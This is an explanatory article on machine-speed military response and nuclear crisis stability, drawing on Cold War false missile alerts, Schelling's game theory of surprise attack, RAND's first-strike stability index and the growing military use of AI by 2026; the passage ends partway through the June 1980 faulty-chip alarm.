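# Machine-speed military response and crisis stability

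## What do "crisis stability" and "machine-speed response" mean?

Crisis stability means that even in a severe crisis, neither side would gain by attacking first out of fear that the other is about to attack. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In a machine-speed response, software detects what looks like an attack and responds before a person could review its action. Warships and computer networks already have defences of this kind. No state is known to leave nuclear retaliation to software alone, but nuclear commanders rely heavily on software to warn them and carry their orders. Armed forces are also adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the surrounding conventional operations. Strategists disagree about whether the extra speed makes war more likely. It could rush leaders into a war that nobody chose, or it could give them better information sooner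 and more time to think.

### A warning call in 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the US West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile. The missile was predicted to land in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski later that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the US nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) wrote that it was chilling to hear the warning staff repeat that they had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

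Under the procedures, the duty officer should have raised the call to a higher level and brought in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) confirm that it was a false alarm. Nobody put Carter on the line. Odom noted that the White House could have connected the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain to support a confident decision. A faster connection would not have supplied the missing confirmation from a second radar.

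### The missile-attack clock

A land-based missile takes a little under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine can fire from much closer, so its missiles may need half that time or less.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what the American system does with that half hour. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Warning teams there judge how confident they are and bring in increasingly senior people. If the data point to a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. Ground radars can confirm the track about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. After the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre can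 send it out in about a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

Estimates vary of how long this leaves the president to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because "less than ten" is an upper limit and NTI's figure is what remains after subtracting the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to launch the missiles. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir that he would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". By any of these estimates, a president might have to choose before radars had confirmed what the satellites detected, or very soon after.

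The deadline applies only to a president who wants to fire the land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. This is called launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. Official American texts often call it "launch under attack", and writers disagree about whether the two terms differ. The option has had military advocates and civilian critics for decades. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called "fire on warning" the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. A Carter administration critique accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but objected to a policy that would require such a quick decision.

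Carnegie Endowment (2019) research restated that objection as two risks, that the president might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false one. It proposed giving the president the means to order a delayed response, an option called "decide under attack". The same year, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) defended keeping the option to launch promptly in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress. They argued that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. They rated the chance of a massive American launch on a false warning as extremely low, since staff had correctly identified every past false warning before it became a presidential decision. They also noted that successive administrations had made it policy not to rely on launching on warning. They worried more that a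 president in the middle of a war, short of time, might misread the purpose of an adversary's limited nuclear strike.

That concern is harder to dismiss than the fear of a surprise attack in peacetime. The false alarms that staff caught in time came when the superpowers were not fighting each other, so analysts could reason that a surprise attack made no sense that day. They could not reason that way during a war.

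### What makes a crisis stable

The pressure to act quickly depends on what a side would lose by waiting. Silos cannot move, so their missiles are lost if a warhead lands on them. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and a country with enough of them can absorb an attack and still retaliate with great force. This ability is called second-strike capability. First-strike advantage is how much better off a side is if it strikes first than if it is struck first. When that advantage is large on both sides, each has a reason to preempt, that is, to attack because it believes the other is about to. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, because each may fear that the other will attack out of fear.

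Design choices change these incentives. As Chambers and colleagues pointed out, the United States cut its land-based missiles from several warheads each to one, which made each silo a less valuable target. An attacker who must use at least one warhead to destroy one warhead gains little by striking first.

Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Improving crisis stability can weaken it. For example, adding submarines might make a state's force safer from attack, and so calm a future crisis, but prompt its rival to build more in peacetime. "Strategic stability" is a loosely used umbrella term. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of it in a 1990 joint statement. According to the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), that statement tied the term closely to first-strike stability, the part of crisis stability that depends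 on what each side's weapons can technically do. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the talks on the New START arms treaty, counted three uses of the term, which a Carnegie Endowment study (2013) lists. The narrow sense combines crisis stability and arms-race stability. The broadest covers peaceful relations in general, which is too broad to help anyone judge a weapon or a procedure.

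Crisis stability prevents only the wars that begin because each side thinks waiting is too dangerous. A government may start a war even when the balance is stable, because it decides that fighting is worth it.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It sorts escalation by how it comes about.

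Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line because it expects to do better that way, as Germany did when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a state intends an action but does not realise that the adversary will see it as escalation. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Officials on their side had raised the possibility of Chinese intervention but dismissed it, and China sent in its army. Escalation is accidental when the action itself is a mistake, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a frontier.

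The remedies also differ. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the side taking it does not know there is a choice to make. Preventing inadvertent steps requires finding out where the other side's thresholds lie, while preventing accidents requires training, discipline and sensible rules of engagement.

Automated defences can cause both accidents and inadvertent escalation. An accident happens if the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, which better software might have avoided. Inadvertent escalation happens if the software works exactly as its owner intended but the adversary interprets the result as the start of a larger attack. Greater accuracy would not prevent that. RAND cited a nuclear version of this problem from the 1980s, when the political scientist Barry Posen argued that NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines during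 a purely conventional war could convince Moscow that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Operations that NATO considered ordinary might have given Soviet leaders a reason to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

### What software already does

Any military response passes through a decision loop of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Forces have automated some of these steps much more than others.

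Machines do most of the *sensing*. In the American nuclear system, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders, carry their orders and connect the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is replacing.

Missile warning still depends on people for *interpreting* the data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated: they detect and track possible launches, and human operators judge what the tracks mean. According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must agree before anyone treats the threat as real.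 These checks take time even when they go well. In March 1980, missiles launched from the Kuril Islands set off another conference call, because the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom joined within a minute. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the call ended when staff had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. The call lasted five minutes, a sixth of the flight time of a real attack.

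Nuclear forces and tactical defences differ at the *deciding* step. A missile skimming the waves may come over a ship's horizon a minute or so before it hits, so the Phalanx gun on American warships searches, tracks and fires without further orders once the crew has set it to automatic. Aegis, the combat system on larger American and allied warships, and Patriot, a land-based air-defence system, let their crews choose how much to automate, from having an operator approve each shot to letting the software engage whatever meets preset criteria unless somebody stops it. Cyber defence is the most automated, since malicious traffic moves in fractions of a second. Filters block connections and isolate infected machines without anyone approving each case. Striking back at the attacker's network raises a separate issue, because that network belongs to someone else. A defence meant to hit long-range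 missiles while their engines still burn would have a few minutes at most, so space-based interceptors raise the question of how much to automate for nuclear forces too.

*Acting* on a nuclear order still takes people, but some of them exercise little judgement. American launch crews check that an order is genuine and turn their keys. As Knight-Boyle observed, they can't check whether it is warranted because they know almost nothing about why the president gave it. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its fifty missiles.

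### Who holds the decision

The usual terms describe a person's authority over the machine. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. An Aegis ship in its automatic setting has a human on the loop, while the American president is in the loop for nuclear launches. These terms don't account for time. An operator with two seconds to veto a shot is formally on the loop but, for most purposes, out of it.

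Predelegation is authority to use force under set conditions, given in advance to subordinates or to a machine. It moves the human decision earlier. A captain who switches a ship's defences to automatic has decided to use force against a class of targets before any have appeared. An American president could in theory delegate nuclear release, though Chambers and colleagues stressed that under current practice the president is expected to authorise a specific strike.

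The Soviet Union built something closer to nuclear predelegation. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would have tried to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If no answer came, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Historians dispute how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article on nuclear risk. Perimeter had a stabilising side despite its frightening reputation, because leaders who are confident that retaliation would follow even if they were killed have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

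### AI in the armed forces in 2026

Little of this is AI in the current sense. Mishra and Reiner point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and older forms of AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Those older programs follow rules that people wrote. The Soviet warning system that raised a false alarm in 1983, which Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov disbelieved, used no machine learning. Newer systems learn patterns from examples, which is difficult for nuclear warning because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train on simulations.

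By 2026 the American military was using the newer kind heavily, mostly outside the nuclear field. In a June interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on protecting NC3 against cyberattack. For missile warning, Agahi described software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to weed out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and a Pentagon plan from September 2026 to combine satellite, radar and other data in search of threats that analysts might miss. Both would speed up interpretation without changing who makes the decision.

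The change had already reached conventional war. During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which Agahi reported cut targeting time significantly. She also cited the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

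The nuclear projects are modest, but that does not guarantee nuclear stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how software could weaken it without any AI in the nuclear system. If software makes conventional war fast enough, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned choice about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or give subordinates launch authority in advance. Its temptation to do so depends on how much it trusts its forces to survive, which varies widely between states.

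## How does the speed of response change the incentive to strike first?

Speed can increase or reduce the incentive to strike first, depending on what gets faster. If a side can respond fast enough to blunt an attack, or to fire back before it loses its weapons, waiting becomes less dangerous and its enemy gains less from surprise. If a side can attack too fast for its enemy to respond, striking first becomes less risky for that side, and the enemy has more to fear from waiting. Speed also gives leaders less time to think and changes how well each side can understand the other. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War and concerned bombers and missiles, but its logic also applies to software.

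### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that examines whether fear alone could push two rational players into a war that neither wanted (Schelling, 1958). The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects the same of him. Similarly, a temptation to attack that is too weak to cause a war between two states by itself might grow as each side thinks about what the other fears.

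Schelling then checked whether the spiral still occurs when both sides calculate properly. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack. Now suppose each side has a fixed chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and both sides know these chances.

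Fear of an irrational attack makes war more likely only if that attack is probable enough to justify striking first. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that restraint is still the better choice, and the danger does not grow. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other should attack in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too. With these payoffs the tipping point is 50 per cent, and above it war is certain. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the players took turns over many rounds. If neither side has enough reason to attack at the start, each can work out that the other has nothing extra to fear, so their suspicions of each other do not escalate.

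The spiral comes back if fear changes the likelihood of attack and not just the calculation. If the householder's hand shakes more as the burglar looks more nervous, and vice versa, each one's nerves make the other more dangerous. Schelling found that a warning system has the same effect even in a perfectly calm government.

A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly require less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

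A simple calculation (not Schelling's) shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each side's chance of attacking during a crisis is 5 per cent, plus some fraction of the chance that the other side will attack. If the fraction is a half, both chances settle at 10 per cent. If it is nine-tenths, they settle at 50 per cent. If it is one or more, they never settle. Schelling's general condition for a stable outcome is that the product of the two sides' reactions to each other is less than one.

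This part of the theory fits automated response closely. A commander who sets the conditions under which software may fire chooses a point on Schelling's trade-off in advance. If the software also raises its own readiness whenever the other side does, the fraction goes up. Two systems that adjust every few seconds could go through the whole spiral before a staff officer could report it, whereas two general staffs might have taken days, with chances to notice and stop.

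Schelling did not think better technology would always solve the problem, because some improvements to a warning system change the trade-off so that its owner accepts more false alarms. Both sides would be better off if both made their alarms less sensitive, but each would be tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How speed moves the threshold

Losses are easier to read than Schelling's payoffs. Suppose a government loses 0 if there is peace. It loses 60 if it strikes first, because the enemy will still retaliate with whatever survives, and 100 if it absorbs the enemy's attack before hitting back. The government believes the probability that the enemy is about to strike is *p*.

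A side that strikes first loses 60 whatever the enemy was going to do. If it waits, it loses 100 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 100*p*. Striking first has the smaller expected loss only when *p* is above 0.60. In general, the threshold is the loss from going first divided by the loss from going second. This is a special case of a rule Schelling gave in a footnote, which compares the loss from attacking by mistake (here 60) with the extra loss from mistakenly failing to attack (here 100 − 60 = 40).

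If the government buys a faster system for retaliating, so that its loss from going second is only 70, the threshold rises to 60/70, or 0.86. It would then have to be almost sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If it instead buys a system for attacking faster, and its loss from going first falls to 30, the threshold drops to 0.30.

Peace is still the best outcome in all three cases, and a government that knew its enemy would not attack would not attack either. Speed changes how much fear it takes to start a war. In the spiral that settled at 50 per cent, a government with a threshold of 0.60 or 0.86 would not attack, but one with a threshold of 0.30 would.

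One side's speed also changes the other side's costs. Suppose only side A acquires a fast attack, which raises side B's cost of going second from 100 to 120. A's threshold is then 0.30, and B's falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If A had acquired fast retaliation instead, B's cost of going first would rise, say to 80, and the thresholds would be 0.86 for A and 0.80 for B. In this game, a fast attack makes both sides more willing to strike first, and fast retaliation makes both less willing. But a lot of military software serves either purpose. A program that matches weapons to targets in seconds is as useful for a first strike as for retaliation.

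### Putting a number on first-strike stability

Analysts at RAND, chiefly the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, tried to measure these incentives for real nuclear forces. Kent, whose memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* RAND published in 2008, objected to the way American planners judged deterrence. They compared what the Soviet Union would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by not starting one, which they put at zero. This test was easy to pass, and it left out the possibility that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Kent argued that in a crisis, leaders on both sides would compare going first with going second.

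*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) set out an early version of the method, and Kent and Thaler built an index on it in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Kent's formula for the cost of a war to one side adds the share of that side's assets destroyed to 0.3 times the share of the enemy's assets that survive. The 0.3 reflects a judgement that leaders care more about limiting damage to their own country than about damaging the enemy. If each side loses 70 per cent of its assets, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

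The damage figures came from simulated exchanges. The side that strikes first attacks targets in order of reward, starting with submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos, and finally areas where submarines might be patrolling. Each side then uses its remaining weapons against the other's population, industry, leadership and forces.

In its usual form the index multiplies two ratios, one for each side:

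index = (cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for side A × (cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for side B

An index near 1 means neither side gains much by striking first, and an index near 0 means at least one side gains a lot. Each ratio equals the threshold in the worked game, so when the two sides have the same costs, the index is the threshold squared.

| Case (both sides alike) | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Threshold | Index |
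|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Fast retaliation | 60 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Fast attack | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Kent's cost formula also shows why launch on warning appeals to some planners. Imagine two sides with most of their missiles in silos. A side that goes first destroys 90 per cent of the enemy's assets and, because it has wrecked much of the enemy's force, loses 40 per cent of its own. Its cost is 0.43, against 1.08 for the victim, and the index is 0.16. Now suppose both sides can launch before the incoming missiles land, so that the victim's reply destroys 80 per cent of the attacker's assets instead of 40. Going first costs 0.83, going second costs 0.96, and the index rises to 0.75. These damage figures are invented, but the effect is real. Chrzanowski (1991) noted in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, a paper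 from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, that American retaliation could be considerably larger if land-based missiles launched promptly or forces were already on alert.

However, the index leaves out the chance of launching on a false warning. It counts the deterrent benefit of firing on warning but not the risk of starting a war by mistake. This is a serious omission for anyone using the index to judge machine-speed response.

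The index also does not show which side is more prone to strike first. Two sides with thresholds of 0.60 each score 0.36, as do two sides with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.40. If each side believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack, both sides in the first pair wait, but in the second pair the side with the 0.40 threshold strikes.

Analysts used these calculations mostly to learn about how forces were based. Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s, but warned that simply cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, because their type and posture mattered more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to nationwide missile defences and found that these generally eroded stability. Chrzanowski thought the detailed results of such studies mattered less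 than what he called the self-evident lesson that forces must be able to survive an attack.

### Why a first-strike advantage need not lead to war

In the worked game a government can only strike or wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, questioned the standard logic by studying games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough by itself to make a crisis unstable. Powell used these games to find general conditions that ensure stability, and so also to identify possible sources of instability.

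A small change to the worked game shows how that could be. Suppose the government can back down, losing 20 in prestige or territory. Striking means a loss of 60, so backing down is better unless the chance of an attack *after a concession* is above 50 per cent. This condition is hard to meet, because an enemy that has just got what it wanted has much less reason to attack than one still locked in a confrontation.

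Speed makes conceding a weaker alternative to striking first. If a fast attack cuts the loss from going first to 30, striking is better than backing down once the chance of an attack after a concession exceeds 12.5 per cent. Speed also leaves less time for a concession to work. The enemy has to receive it, believe it and call off its forces, which takes hours or days of diplomacy. If automated forces are already exchanging fire, the offer may arrive too late to affect what they do.

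### Doubt about what the other side believes

Schelling's calming result depended on both sides seeing the same numbers. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models what happens when they don't. In each period, two groups decide whether to stay peaceful or attack. Each has a very accurate but imperfect private estimate of how much peace is worth. Neither knows the other's estimate exactly, so neither can be certain what the other will do.

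They separated two motives for attacking. The *predatory* motive is what a side gains by attacking an enemy that would have stayed peaceful, and the *preemptive* motive is what it gains by attacking an enemy that is itself attacking. When both sides know everything, only the predatory motive matters, because peace can hold as long as neither side gains by attacking a peaceful enemy. Both motives matter when each side has its own private estimate, even if the errors in those estimates are vanishingly small.

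In the worked game, a side that attacks a peaceful enemy ends up 60 worse off than under peace. If the enemy is about to strike, attacking first cuts the loss from 100 to 60, a saving of 40. Peace survives doubt about the enemy's intentions only if the loss from attacking a peaceful enemy is larger than this saving, as it is here. With fast retaliation, the loss is 60 and the saving only 10, so peace is safer. With fast attack, the loss is 30 and the saving is 70, so peace collapses, even though both sides would still prefer it.

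When the two sides have the same costs, this comes down to whether the threshold is above 0.5. A government on the edge of attacking knows that its enemy's estimate is about as likely to be slightly more pessimistic than its own as slightly more optimistic. It therefore has to assume a roughly 50% chance that the enemy will attack, and it strikes if that chance is enough to justify striking. When the costs differ, the thresholds must add up to more than 1. In the earlier example where only A had a fast attack, they were 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 0.80, so peace fails that test as well.

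This makes a low threshold more dangerous than it looked in Schelling's version, where a government with a threshold of 0.30 was safe as long as everyone knew that the basic chance of attack was, say, 5 per cent. Without that shared knowledge, a basic chance of 5 per cent no longer guarantees the government's safety.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel found in their model that adding weapons always supports peace when both sides know everything, but not when they have private doubts. Extremely destructive weapons tend to deter, because it makes little difference who strikes first. Weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic rifles in civil wars, can be destabilising if they hurt the side that strikes second much more than the side that strikes first. Fast conventional strikes, and cyberattacks that disable a defence before it can act, could plausibly have the same effect. The later journal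 article, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), also concluded that more weapons may help or hurt peace.

In the same model, peace can hold between unequal sides where equal sides would fight, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first. This holds only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive. Racing to match a rival's automated forces might therefore be less stable than accepting a modest lag, though that depends heavily on the costs.

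### Three effects of speed

The thresholds and the index measure first-strike advantage, which depends partly on how likely a surprise attack is to succeed. In an example of Schelling's, winning by surprise is worth 1.2 and peace is worth 1, so both sides attack. If a better defence means that surprise works only half the time, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.6, and peace becomes possible as long as each side's chance of attacking irrationally stays below 40 per cent. Schelling therefore concluded that a side may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's alarm system.

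*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a similar calculation for a disarming nuclear strike, as a contrast in a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence. Ignoring any fixed cost of attacking, if a failed strike brings a loss of 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's ability to retaliate is worthwhile when the prize is worth at least about 11. The prize must be worth 100 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 900 if it is 10 per cent. Anything that raises the odds of success, such as AI that could track submarines and mobile missiles, therefore greatly increases the temptation to strike first.

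Speed can also create new targets. Chrzanowski warned of this in 1991, when American planners hoped that better intelligence and quick retargeting would let them manage with fewer weapons. If the retaliatory force came to depend on a few critical sensing and control facilities, he wrote, "a first-strike instability of a new sort could arise". In the worked game, fast retaliation cuts the loss from going second to 70 only if the network behind it survives the first strike. If the enemy can destroy the network first, the loss returns to 100 or higher, and the enemy has a new reason to attack the network first.

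A side can reduce the disadvantage of striking second by responding before the blow lands or by making sure its forces survive it. Both reduce the incentive to strike first, but only survival lets leaders wait for better evidence. Schelling compared the nuclear balance to a Western gunfight. If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first, and both would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. A state that automates its retaliation because its forces are vulnerable leaves them vulnerable. Sometimes it has no choice, because submarines are expensive and a small country has nowhere to hide missiles.

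Haste also makes decisions less predictable. *The Strategy of Conflict* describes government as an imperfect decision system, in which a quick choice may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and how forceful a particular adviser is. Someone with delegated authority may decide differently from the president or cabinet that delegated it. Software removes some of this variation by applying the same rule each time, but people wrote that rule before the crisis, without knowing what the crisis would be about.

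Faster response changes what each side can infer about the other, which may be its most important and least discussed effect. Schelling stressed that a state that isn't planning an attack needs its enemy to be able to see that. When an attack requires slow preparations, such as fuelling bombers, moving troops and sending submarines to sea, their absence reassures the enemy. If software can launch an attack from a normal peacetime posture, the enemy has no such preparations to look for, and the appearance of calm is no longer reassuring.

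The rules in the software are even harder to observe. Schelling noticed this problem with human-run alert systems, whose danger depends on "how long one will wait to be 'sure'" and on what risks a government will accept in an emergency. Satellites can photograph a radar, but they cannot show what standard of evidence its operators use. In an automated system, that standard is a software setting that the owner can change overnight.

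Faster sensing can also give each side better information. A government that can check within a minute that the enemy's bombers are still on the ground has less need to guess. But Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result suggests some caution, since tiny private doubts were enough to matter in their model. The information helps when both sides have it and each knows the other does, so one side's secret intelligence is not enough, however good it is.

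A single system can have all three effects, and some may be stabilising while others are destabilising. Launch on warning raises the index, takes away time to deliberate and makes the other side's false alarms more worrying. A fast defence that can only shoot down incoming weapons reduces the gain from surprise, and it does little harm to deliberation if a mistaken shot only wastes an interceptor. If that defence can also intercept the few missiles the enemy has left after its owner strikes first, the enemy will see it as an aid to a first strike.

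### What the models leave out

The index measured only first-strike stability. Kent did not think anyone could quantify the rest of crisis stability, which depends on psychological stress, ambiguous information and mistaken beliefs about the enemy's intentions. Two of the three effects of speed fall mostly in that unquantified part.

Leaders may also not decide by rationally comparing outcomes. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) models how people make decisions. Leaders might, for example, become fatalistic. A leader convinced that war is inevitable has in effect set *p* at 1, and then striking is the better choice if going first is even slightly better than going second. This is true whether the threshold is 0.86 or 0.30. If short deadlines encourage fatalism, time to deliberate is more valuable than the index would suggest.

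The worked game also assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting if no nuclear attack comes, which is wrong if the two sides are already fighting. Suppose a government is losing a conventional war and will lose 40 by waiting even if the enemy never uses nuclear weapons. The loss is still 60 from striking first and 100 from going second. The threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.33, even though neither side can launch any faster. In the fast-attack case, where the loss from going first is 30, the government would strike even if it did not fear a nuclear attack, because it would lose more by waiting. A fast conventional war could therefore unsettle a nuclear balance.

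In Trager's model (*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, 2024), however, an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because governments try harder to avoid a small war that could turn nuclear. An unstable nuclear balance might therefore mean fewer but more dangerous crises. Whether that is better overall depends on how often crises begin by accident, since caution about starting a war doesn't prevent accidental ones.

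Most of these models also have only two players. In a footnote, Schelling discussed Arthur Lee Burns's work on a third party that provokes a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear. This worry is less far-fetched for forces that respond automatically to cyberattacks than it was when the act had to involve a bomber or a missile, because the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell quickly who is responsible.

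Finally, in all of these models, even the 2025 model of the race to artificial general intelligence, each player weighs costs and decides whether to act. Automated forces instead follow rules that people chose earlier, possibly without knowing the other side's rules, and the two sets of rules may interact in ways that neither designer foresaw. Schelling's warning-system model is closest to this situation, because each side sets its standard of evidence in advance and is then bound by it. But the model assumes that the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is known, whereas for real systems it has to be estimated from the record of their mistakes.

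## How often have warning systems been wrong?

The best public record of false warnings covers eighteen months of the American system. After two serious errors in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. They published the counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts assessed it in a conference call. The posts were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that collected the warning data; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon's main command centre and its backup. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held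 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats, or one possible threat every two or three days.

Most of these errors came from Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The operators had set the satellites so that they wouldn't miss a launch, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground also look like rocket engines in infrared.

If a detection still looked dangerous, the officers moved to a second level of call, which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began measures to protect the forces. They did this four times in 1979 and 1980. Real objects set off two of the four alarms. The one that reached Odom in October 1979 began when a radar tracked a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the one in March 1980 came from Soviet training launches. Computers produced the other two. NORAD staff guessed that computers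 or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

No one had ever convened the third level of call, which would have brought in the president. So the system was wrong every few days at the lowest level, about every four and a half months at the middle level, and never at the top.

### 1979: a test that looked like an attack

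On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. The usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, is a distortion according to the same source. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported after a four-month investigation that testers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

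The false data ran for three minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from the data's first appearance to judge that no attack was under way. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded at the eight-minute mark that an attack *was* under way, with 1,400 missiles on the screens. These accounts contradict each other, and if the second is right, the staff came much closer to believing the alarm.

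In the meantime ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The error came to light when the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, which made the staff sceptical from the start.

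Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, told a more frightening version in a memoir. In his account, Brzezinski woke at three in the morning to a call reporting 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but the hour and the numbers look more like the alarm of June 1980, so the memoir may have combined the two.

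### 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check its lines to them. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, describes the false alarm of 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds the count jumped to 200. In less than two minutes its bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the count was 2,020 land-based missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

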